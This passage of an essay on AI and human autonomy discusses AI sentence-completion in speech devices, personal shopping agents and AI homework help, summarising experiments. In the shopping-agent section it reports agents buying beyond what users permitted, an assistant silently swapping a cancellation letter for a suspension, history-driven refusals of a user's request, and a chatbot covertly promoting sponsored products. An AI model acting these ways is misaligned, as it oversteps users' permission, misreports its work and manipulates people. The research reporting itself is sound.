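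Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that present AI systems have no duties and cannot literally respect anyone, because they are not moral agents. But an AI system still ought to be built so that it does not hinder human autonomy, they say, in the same sense that a clock ought to show the right time. The corresponding duties fall on the people who design, sell, use and regulate the system.

One hindrance they list is "cognitive heteronomy", in which someone willingly defers to another's judgment and stops forming their own. They say AI systems should discourage it. By that standard, the bookkeeper could have a complaint about her assistant's design even though it never deceived her and she is glad to have it.

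## Speech devices that complete sentences for disabled users

The bookkeeper can ignore her assistant and tell her daughter in her own words what she thinks of a job, but some people who cannot speak easily now use devices in which an AI system supplies part of the sentence. These devices are a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which also includes manual signs, picture books and word lists. An AAC device speaks or displays whatever its user types or selects. Users include people with cerebral palsy and people who have lost their speech through a stroke, motor neurone disease or cancer.

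### Why slow typing shuts people out

Conversational speech runs at 120 to 185 words a minute. Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), in *'What I Think about When I Type about Talking'*, give a rate of 8 to 10 words a minute for people who type with one finger or with their eyes. People who use switch scanning, moving through the letters on a screen and pressing a switch to select one, average about 1.7. At these rates, a twenty-word sentence takes a speaker about eight seconds, a one-finger typist more than two minutes, and a switch user nearly twelve minutes.

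Other people rarely wait that long. According to Waller and colleagues, a pause of half a second disrupts the flow of talk, one of more than three seconds is awkward, and pauses lower the other person's opinion of the AAC user. For *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AAC users about humor. Six said that the moment for a joke is short and that they are always falling behind. One said she sometimes sacrifices what she wants to say because it is too long.

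Stored phrases work well for ordering coffee, where both sides know roughly what comes next. They are much less useful for gossip, argument or storytelling, which people adapt to the listener. An AAC user may therefore have firm opinions and full confidence in them, but few chances to express them before the subject changes. In Mackenzie's terms, the user lacks opportunity, and also loses recognition when others mistake slowness for having little to say.

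### From a few typed words to a sentence

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. It gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats until the sentence ends. In an AAC device, the starting text contains the user's typed words and usually some instructions. It may also include facts about the user or a transcript of what the other person has just said. The user can ignore the result, or accept or edit it and have the device speak it or show it on the screen.

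Designs differ in how much they leave to the user. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) uses a large language model to predict only the next letter, so the user still picks every word. SpeakFaster, described in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Venugopalan, Seaver and colleagues, 2024), expands abbreviations into phrases. In an invented example, a user types "hwyd" and gets "how was your day". Other systems build a sentence from a few keywords. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) calls predicting entire utterances the field's long-standing "holy grail". Commercial products have started to move in this direction. In *Using Smart Prompt to expand vocabulary*, the speech therapist Brenda Del Monte describes introducing an AAC user to a tool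 in the Grid software that expands a single word.

The best-documented personal system belongs to Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who lost his speech at fifteen and usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he built the system and then used it for three months. He first saved his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months, which produced 19,764 messages. After removing messages that were too private or offensive, the team split each remaining message after every word and trained a model to complete it from each of those points. For example, the model had to complete "hello," with "how are you?".

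When Weinberg presses the space bar after a word, the finished app sends his unfinished message to the model and shows a suggested continuation after the cursor. He can type over it or tap to accept as many of its words as he wants. The model receives only the message he is typing, not what the other person has said.

### Speed, effort and control

Research on AAC users' reactions to large language models goes back to *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023). Twelve AAC users tried live suggestions for extending short replies, answering biographical questions and asking for help. They thought the suggestions could save time, physical effort and mental effort, but wanted the phrases to match their own style.

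Measured gains in speed are modest. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023), an earlier paper on SpeakFaster, reports that two people with ALS, a form of motor neurone disease, typed with their eyes 29 to 60 percent faster using the system than using conventional methods. In simulations, it saved 57 percent more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard, which matters to people who find every selection tiring. Nineteen people who don't use AAC made similar savings when typing on phones, but their speed changed little, perhaps because reading suggestions takes time.

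Even a 60 percent gain would only take someone from nine words a minute to about fourteen, roughly a tenth of the speed of speech. To come close to normal conversation, a device has to supply whole clauses or sentences, and therefore more of the content. So the designs that increase opportunity most usually also put authenticity most at risk.

Weinberg accepted a suggestion in only 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2 percent, and most often took a single word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, a difference Weinberg and colleagues call marginal. The difference may partly reflect the kind of message in which he accepted suggestions. He also types over three times as fast as the one-finger typists described above, who have more to gain from suggestions. The suggestions helped him most when he was explaining his research. During two rushed hours at an airport, he rejected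 all 130 suggestions. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5.

In the humor study, Weinberg and colleagues examined how much control people would give up for speed. Five of the AAC users tried four joke-writing interfaces in role-played conversations, such as ordering a pizza. The interface that let them choose which parts of the conversation to joke about best matched what they meant. Another, called Full-auto, wrote a joke from the conversation without any user input, and some participants liked it best because it was simple. The researchers conclude that AAC users will trade agency for efficiency when timing is critical.

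The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Only four people tried Full-auto. One ignored it and typed all his own comments. Another asked for at least 24 new suggestions, used three after editing them, and otherwise wrote their own jokes. It was mainly the other two who seemed willing to trade. Asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, one of them said, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

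The same woman let Full-auto answer when her conversation partner asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza. It compared the taste to "a funky dance party in your mouth". The researchers were surprised that she had let a machine answer a question about her personal preference. But people who speak easily also dodge questions with jokes, and if she wanted a laugh, the device produced a joke quickly enough for the conversation. Letting it answer would have been more worrying if someone had asked where she wanted to live.

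### One sentence from keyboard to listener

Weinberg was once describing a study in which a person with cerebral palsy had examined their own experience. He had typed part of a sentence when the app suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." The suggestion was accurate, so he accepted it, though he had not intended to say it.

The suggestion gave the user eight more words for very little effort, and the listener got a fuller account of the study. He read the words and agreed with them, so the sentence passes an endorsement test. Without the suggestion, he might have ended it differently, perhaps by saying what he found moving or unconvincing. For someone who needs two minutes to type an alternative, accepting a suggestion may mean only that it was good enough. Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept longer predictions as they tire.

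A single unplanned clause does little harm, but over time Weinberg noticed the model pulling his conversations toward familiar patterns and vocabulary, which he felt was narrowing his expression. He had already narrowed the training material himself, because knowing that the app saved his words made him swear less, hold back dark jokes, and once return to his old notes app to complain about a neighbor. He and his colleagues then filtered out offensive messages, partly because he didn't trust the model to swear at the right moment. This was a sensible way to control risky remarks, but it also made the suggestions politer than he would have been.

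The listener might now ask which themes the study found. If Weinberg knows, he can explain the clause or correct it, and he is answerable for it even though he did not compose it. Someone who had accepted the clause without understanding it could do neither. Answerability is a better guide here than who produced the words, since speaking people borrow phrases all the time. But answering a follow-up question takes time, and a listener who won't wait may never learn that the user could have answered.

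Listeners may also doubt that the words are the user's own without asking. One friend told Weinberg that since he had started using the app, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." About 98 percent of his messages contained no accepted suggestion, so the friend was almost always doubting words Weinberg had typed himself. Other people read his screen as he typed and mistook suggestions he hadn't accepted for his own words.

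Recognition can also improve. At a lab meeting and on a visit to a technology company, Weinberg felt the suggestions made him "shine" in front of colleagues and new acquaintances. Frisch and colleagues argue that AI may improve a listener's view of an AAC user by producing the kind of message the listener expects, or worsen it by creating the false impression that the AI controls what the user says. They propose teaching conversation partners what the AI can and cannot do. It is unknown how often either effect occurs, because the studies described here asked users about their experience and did not measure listeners' opinions. Users may also doubt their own authorship, as people who write with AI often do.

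### Doubts about who is speaking

One reason some professionals worry about authorship is the history of facilitated communication, in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard or letter board, supposedly to help them point to letters. Controlled tests have overwhelmingly found that the messages come from the helper. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, argue that some uses of language models in speech devices are similar enough to facilitated communication to raise the same ethical problem.

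They demonstrate this with ChatGPT. In one example, it chats pleasantly about rain and a pub crawl, relying only on what the other person says. In another, it receives a short profile of someone who lives in Mansfield and likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produces matching small talk. The profile might be accurate, or a carer might have guessed it. Either way, the listener hears fluent remarks and credits them to the user, who may not have chosen or even understood them.

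Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that every device with a language model works like this. The comparison fits best where the user cannot read the suggestions, reject them or say something else. It fits Weinberg poorly, since he starts each message and checks what the model adds. For cases in between, it could help to adapt the tests used for facilitated communication and ask the user about something that the carer doesn't know and the device has no data on. Professionals and users are still discussing the subject. Communication Matters' *CM Abstract Booklet* (2026) lists a session on building AI tools in Grid and an AAC user's critique of facilitated communication.

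Another way to protect authorship is to predict only what the user has said before. The GenieTalk prototype saves every sentence its user speaks and offers relevant ones again as she types. If it retrieves "I went home last night in a taxi", she can keep the first five words and write a new ending. This lets her speak faster while still using her own words. Annalu Waller, who helped design the system and uses it to support her own speech, says it was the first time she felt she was communicating with her own voice. Waller and colleagues report no other user's experience, and reuse cannot help with a thought the user has never expressed.

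Griffiths and colleagues point out that children who are still learning language need extra time to produce a message and, often, to work out what they think. In an example they adapt, a therapist looks at a photograph with a child and asks how the child felt that day. The child selects "nervous" on the device, and the therapist then asks who the story is about. A model that turned the first word into a polished paragraph might save the child effort but also remove the questions through which children learn to tell their own stories. This concern is based on how children learn to communicate, and no trial has yet confirmed it. If it is right, the model would harm competence as well as authenticity, because the child does not yet have a settled style or set of opinions for it to match.

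### Whether setting the terms of help is enough

Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, think that designers of assistive technology have focused on the wrong goal. They reviewed 90 papers on the social side of such technology and found that researchers often treated autonomy as doing things without help, even though many disabled people want help on terms they choose. They propose a different goal, "relational sovereignty", which is the recognized authority to decide when to act alone or rely on others, and under what conditions. On this view, people are dependent when they have no say over the terms, whether or not anyone is helping them.

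They set out the possibilities in a matrix, here with an example of each from their review:

| | Others set the terms | The person's terms are upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | People who don't use voice chat feel isolated in virtual worlds built around speech | People with chronic illness can rest without losing later support |
| Acting with help | Families wait months for insurers to approve a child's device | People who stutter design meeting tools, such as an "I'm not done" signal |

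The proposal explains why two people could use the same sentence-completing device with very different results. One might choose the device, switch it off with close friends and decide what personal information it holds, while a clinic might set up the other's without asking them. The proposal's contrast with autonomy is less new than it looks, because relational theorists of autonomy rejected self-sufficiency long ago. Mackenzie's account also already covers much of what Jang and colleagues want, under the headings of freedom, opportunity and social recognition.

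Their more distinctive idea is that users should also decide what counts as success. Designers commonly measure words per minute, but one AAC user told Waller that he would want to keep his often unusual sentence structure because it is part of how he wants others to see him. A device that corrected his grammar might make him sound more fluent, but it would remove the sentence structure he wants to keep.

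Jang and colleagues developed the framework by interpreting research papers, mostly from institutions in richer countries, and did not test whether people with more say over their devices do better. Weinberg's experience offers a partial test, because few users will have as much say as he did. He designed the app, selected its training data, and could rewrite its instructions or turn the suggestions off. He still found that it narrowed what he said, and his friend still wondered who was talking. This control made the problems easier to notice and correct, but did not prevent them.

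Jang and colleagues could reply that the friend withheld the recognition from others that sovereignty requires. But the friend did not object to Weinberg's using AI. People can fully accept a user's right to choose that help and control the device, and still be unsure which words are his.

The proposal also gives less guidance when someone has few options or has not yet formed the aims that the terms should serve. A switch user may be free to refuse every suggestion, but if the alternative is twelve minutes of typing, that freedom is of little use without a faster way to say something else. A child cannot yet set all the terms of a storytelling lesson, and a therapist who sets some of them is doing something very different from an insurer who delays a device. The difference is whether the help leaves the child better able to decide what to say, which depends on the skills Mackenzie places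 under self-governance.

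## Personal agents that choose and buy for the user

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating websites, email and other accounts on its user's behalf. When it shops for them, users see much less of what it does than they would with a speech device, which usually lets them read a suggested sentence before it is spoken. The agent can affect self-determination even if it leaves the user's skills, values and confidence unchanged, because it determines which options the user gets to consider.

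### What Dots and Muse can do

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for paying ChatGPT users in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their tasks. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarizes a trial by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. Newton's Dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped complete an insurance broker's document by finding the lease and searching city websites and budget documents. Fortune reported that by early December, Dots were open to subscribers paying $20 a month and could browse, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connected. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the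 company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions.

Dots AI agents pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which gives them a payment token instead of the user's card details. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet opened to US Pro subscribers in November, and OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

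Most people seem to want to approve purchases. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In the paper's own experiment, fifteen people acted as shoppers in 270 cases and marked how far an agent could go without asking them. Sixteen AI models went further than these people allowed, sometimes buying while reporting that important product information was missing. The models were told to contact the user only when necessary, which pushed them towards buying. The experiment also held the product fixed, so it tested whether an agent should buy what it had found but not what else it might have found.

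### Where options disappear

Suppose a nurse wants to stop working nights. She is decisive, knows what she values and trusts her own judgment, but she has very little time. She asks her agent to find a part-time course starting in January for under $2,000 that would get her into daytime work, and to enrol her.

| Step | What the agent does | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Turns the request into search terms, such as "part-time nursing certificate" | Courses that lead out of nursing |
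| Search | Collects results from the sites it can use | Colleges that rank low or whose sites block agents |
| Shortlist | Opens a few pages and sends a few inquiries | Colleges that give dates only by phone or reply late |
| Choice | Picks one course | The rest of the shortlist |
| Approval | Shows the course, the total and the card | Whatever she refuses |

Some of these losses come from sellers rather than from the agent's judgment. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that merchants' fraud filters may block the payment, so a seller can drop out even after the agent has chosen it.

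The nurse can refuse the course or ask for alternatives. But if the first search left out teacher training, which she would have loved, she has no reason to ask about it. Her approval of the nursing certificate may be sincere and well informed about the certificate, even though she never saw the other option.

### What agents pick in experiments

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what sways an agent's choice. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 layouts, shuffling positions and randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row but differed in which columns they preferred. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product in the bottom right corner had a 4.5 percent chance of being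 chosen, and moving it to the middle of the top row raised that chance about fivefold. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

The choices were also concentrated. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same Fitbit from eight fitness watches 45 percent of the time, while the other two AI models picked it about 25 percent of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. The agents' instructions said that the customer had no particular requirements, so these results show what agents buy when the user leaves everything to them. Telling the agents to put price first did make them more sensitive to price. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on people, who also tend to favor products near the top of a page.

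*Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents had to search for businesses, question them and accept an offer, which involves much more searching than choosing among eight products on one screen. They took the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and seldom took the third. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of getting what they asked for minus the price) fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

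Many busy people take the first acceptable offer. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but the user loses out when a better business replies more slowly. The two studies also found different effects of position. In Microsoft's market, the leading models chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of their position in the search results, and the bias appeared only when offers arrived. So the stage at which agents miss good options probably depends on how a market works as well as on the model.

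*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) later found that models also picked the first option too often in 113,472 trials where they chose between two closely matched headphones or coffee machines. The researchers also added a line such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one product, then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent.

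Their main model was GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026 standards. OpenAI has said that Dots use GPT-6 Astra, which none of these three studies tested. Newer models may well compare offers more carefully. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, newer releases made fewer mistakes in following instructions. But one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a newer model can have a different bias rather than a smaller one.

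### What delegation adds

Microsoft's market also provides evidence in favor of agents. With ordinary search, agents running on the leading models did better for customers than choosing at random among businesses that offered the right items, or buying the cheapest without checking for extras such as parking. When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. An agent can ask a dozen restaurants about parking with almost no effort, which few people would bother to do.

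The gain could be larger for people who cannot manage the search at all. Someone with poor eyesight, little energy or a weak grasp of official language may give up halfway through an insurance form. An agent that finds them one decent policy clearly expands their opportunities, because they would otherwise have none. The market experiments could not measure this benefit because they used simulated customers, but the paperwork that Newton's Dot handled makes it plausible.

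Many lost options also matter little. A user whose agent overlooks a stapler can still have what Raz considers an adequate range of options. If the nurse hands over her household shopping and spends the time thinking about her career, she has probably gained self-determination. The choice of course matters more because it affects what work she will do and who she might become.

### How little approval reveals

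After enrolling, the nurse is as competent and self-assured as before. She can explain to a colleague why the certificate suits her, and would defend it if the colleague disagreed. Her self-governance and self-authorization are unchanged. Her opportunities may have grown or shrunk, and we can't tell which from her satisfaction. Unlike the man in Raz's pit, who knows he is trapped, she may not notice if they have shrunk.

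Finding out would require comparing what the agent showed her with what she would have found alone. After a night shift, she might have read only the first ten search results, and the agent could easily have done better. The experiments show that agents' selections are skewed, but not that their users end up with fewer good options than people who search for themselves.

Users who approve a purchase can also fail to notice influence over their choice among the options they see. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book after secretly marking a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. People using a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time. When a chatbot only listed those books first, the rate was 26.8 percent, which was not a significant difference.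 When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, the rate was 61.2 percent, and fewer than one in four users of that chatbot reported noticing any bias.

The participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. People may reasonably keep a book they expect to enjoy, whoever recommended it, so their approval, even after the disclosure, is weak evidence of how much the sponsor had influenced their choice.

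In Mackenzie's terms, hidden persuasion of this kind threatens freedom, and a narrow search threatens opportunity. Meta's plan for Muse could create a motive for both. A company that takes a cut of each sale earns nothing when its agent advises the user to wait, and if the cut varied between sellers, the company would gain by favoring those that paid more. This possible motive is a reason to check Muse's choices, but it isn't evidence that Muse steers them.

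### Changing direction

An agent that remembers its user can search faster, but its memory may hinder a user who changes their mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's current instruction without permission.

In one of Yang's studies, six models each spent ten rounds discussing a dismissed employee with a simulated executive, who then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation and wrote every letter, so the conversation had caused the refusals.

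Yang then tested how people respond, using scripted replies instead of a live model. The 360 participants played investors who had worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to back a startup. They later decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When it supplied one, 53 of 60 people sent it. Another 60 people received a letter that only suspended the investment, and the assistant didn't mention the change. In this group, 45 people sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation. Participants could request changes, and anyone who pointed out the error got a correct letter. This group rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the first group rated theirs.

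Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, but the letter may not have changed all their minds, since 26 of the 60 people who got the right letter also ended up preferring suspension. Even so, many people approved the wrong action with the full text in front of them. If the nurse tells her agent that she wants to leave health care and it keeps searching mainly for nursing courses, she will have less to check than they did. Yang tested letters in an invented scenario and did not test purchases or memory built up over months, so we don't know how large the problem is for shopping agents.

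Users sometimes want an assistant to follow their earlier instructions over their later requests. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant was enforcing a rule the user had made, whereas an agent that infers a rule from past purchases has no permission from the user to enforce it.

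### Human advisers and shops also filter

Nobody chooses from everything that exists. Shops decide what to stock, travel agents may favor hotels that pay them commission, and even a close friend advising a nurse about work might not think of teaching. If unseen filtering were enough to destroy self-determination, no one would ever have had any, so an argument against agents needs a more specific objection.

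AI shopping agents differ from human agents in scale. A careless travel agent misleads only their own customers, who can try a competitor that chooses differently. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If many of them shopped through the same model, a product it never picked might lose enough sales to be discontinued, even for people who shop in person. One update could also redirect all those purchases at once. Competing agents would help, since Allouah and colleagues found that different models favored different products.

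*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) points out that a human assistant has a life and surroundings of their own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's. When filtering options for the nurse, a human assistant might mention a cousin who left nursing to teach, which nothing in the nurse's email would suggest. The paper also discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and others that assistants should avoid actions their users would find surprising. This is sensible for payments, but in a search it could remove the options that the nurse had not thought of.

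These are differences of degree as long as the nurse can still search for courses herself. They would become a difference in kind if colleges accepted applications only from agents, or if she had no other practical way to search. The agent would then decide which courses she could consider, even if it offered her many.

An agent could also be more open about its filtering than most shops are. It could record every option it considered and, before asking for approval, tell the nurse that it had searched only for nursing courses and that four colleges had blocked it, so she would know where else to look. Few people would read such a note every time they bought toothpaste, so the agent would need to learn which purchases call for one. Shimizu and colleagues could predict fairly well from 30 to 40 of a person's answers how far that person would let an agent go without asking. But what their program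 learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels, so the nurse's household shopping may not show how much she wants to know about a course.

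## Help with study that raises scores and lowers persistence

Once the nurse's agent has enrolled her, she still has to pass the course. Suppose it includes a statistics module and she has done no mathematics since school. An AI assistant that explains each step, or gives her the answer, lets her hand in better homework in less time. If it helps her earn the certificate, she gains a real chance of daytime work. But the help may also reduce her competence, and so her self-governance.

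### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

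Participants solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group while they had the AI, but they solved fewer and skipped more after it was removed.

| Trial | Solved unaided: AI group | Solved unaided: control | Effect size | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
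| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In the first trial, Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This was a flaw, because the rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, where someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second trial therefore tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so that both groups lost help. The gap in correct answers shrank to about a third of its earlier size, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be chance. The third trial used reading questions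 from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test, and found clear gaps in both correct answers and skipping.

So the evidence that unaided performance fell is stronger than the evidence that persistence fell. The two measures overlap, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In both fraction trials, skipping accounts for about half of the gap in correct answers.

In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't establish that asking for answers caused the worse results. The few who reported not using the AI at all solved 89 percent, far more than the control group, so these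 groups probably differed in ability or motivation even though their scores on the easy fractions were similar.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it used to. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out what they can do, which could weaken their self-trust. Writing with AI may have the same effect.

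A simpler explanation is that the control group had more practice. The first of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared earlier in the session. Someone who had worked it out then was better prepared than someone who had copied 11/20 from the sidebar. If that explains the lower scores, the AI kept people from learning something but did not damage an ability they already had. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a convenient tool.

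### A Turkish school and ten years of homework

The best-known earlier trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested mathematics tutors in classrooms with nearly a thousand high school students. The tutors were built on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Students whose tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice problems than classmates who had only books and notes, but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. Students whose tutor had safeguards scored 127 percent higher than the control group on practice problems and about the same on the exam.

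The harm was smaller than the percentages suggest. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the control group averaged only 0.32 out of 1 on the exam and that students with the ordinary tutor scored 0.054 less. That difference is about a fifth of the typical spread in marks, close to the effect in Liu and colleagues' second trial.

When the researchers asked the ordinary GPT-4 tutor for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice marks but had no detectable effect on their answers to the matching exam questions. Students who had studied a faulty solution would probably have repeated its mistakes in the exam, so Bastani and colleagues infer that most students copied the solutions without trying to understand them. Unaided performance also fell in Liu and colleagues'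 trials, where GPT-5 had the correct solutions, so more accurate models do not solve this problem.

Students with the ordinary tutor did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the safeguarded tutor overestimated how well they had done. An endorsement test based on their opinions at the time would have missed the harm.

In both studies the researchers decided who got an assistant, but at home students decide for themselves. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of that choice in ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative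 to graph problems by 26.9 percent in college, 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school. It did not detectably change among fifth graders, who have less freedom to use a chatbot.

The students may have put the time they saved to better use, but there are signs that they also learned less. A separate ALEKS test, used to place students in college mathematics courses, includes a few questions chosen at random. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 60 percent chance of getting such a question right would now have about a 53 percent chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help during the test.

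Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the study times and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests still makes AI the most likely cause. But the records are weak evidence about persistence, because a student who finishes quickly by copying has not given up on getting an answer.

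### Losing a skill and losing self-governance

If the nurse passes the module and within a year forgets how to calculate a standard deviation by hand, it would be odd to call her less autonomous. Most sailors can't find their position from the stars now that satellites do it for them, but they are no worse at deciding where to go and can get there more safely.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, take a similar view of programmers who can no longer write code unaided. If these programmers produce better programs with an AI assistant than they once did alone, they have lost some autonomy in that task but may have gained more in pursuing larger goals.

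Whether a lost skill matters to autonomy depends on what the person needs it for. A sailor who loves old methods of navigation and thinks of himself as someone who can cross an ocean without electronics loses part of his practical identity if he forgets those methods. A teenager who never learns fractions mainly loses opportunities, because she may be unable to follow algebra and so lose access to courses and jobs she has not yet thought about. The nurse's forgotten formula would matter more if her new job required her to check machine-produced statistics.

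Persistence is different because people need it for almost anything they decide to do. Mackenzie counts self-control and decisiveness among the skills of self-governance, and *Making autonomy an instrument* (Racine, Kusch and colleagues, 2021) also lists self-control among the abilities that make up autonomy. Someone who has settled values but drops every plan when it becomes tedious does not live by those values. If the nurse has resolved to leave night work but closes her book whenever a problem takes more than a minute, she is failing by her own standards rather than a teacher's.

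Needing help to persist does not seem to be automatically a loss of self-governance. People can rely on others for persistence as they rely on satellites for navigation. Study groups, coaches and spouses keep people at tasks they would otherwise abandon, and a relational theorist would not call someone less autonomous for needing them. An assistant could do the same by breaking the module into short tasks and reminding the nurse why she enrolled. But the help has to keep her at what she decided to do. An assistant that supplies the answer as soon as she is stuck gets the homework done without helping her persist.

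Liu and colleagues' trials do not show that anyone's self-governance fell, because the participants gave up on problems that strangers had set them and lost nothing by doing so. Skipping a dull fraction problem in those conditions may be a sensible use of effort. A person who stuck at every assigned task would resemble Hill's deferential wife more than a model of autonomy. The trials do point to one way AI help might weaken people's commitment to their own projects. A direct test would let participants choose a goal that matters to them, such as learning Spanish, and compare how many abandon it with and without an assistant.

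Such a trial would also need to last for months. Participants in Liu and colleagues' trials spent about 15 minutes on the whole task and did the final problems immediately after losing the AI, so these trials can't show whether the effect fades within an hour or builds up over years of daily use. The Turkish trial ran for four sessions in one term, but each exam came in the same 90-minute session as the practice. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This result doesn't support the fear that harm accumulates, but it is only weak evidence against it because the pooled studies measured learning in different ways.

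For now, it would be an exaggeration to call these effects an overall loss of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent person who can speak for themselves, from an ideal that people achieve to varying degrees. Nothing in the experiments suggests that fifteen minutes with a chatbot threatens basic autonomy. The more plausible worry is about students who use one every day while they are still forming their work habits.

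### Skilled decisions with AI support

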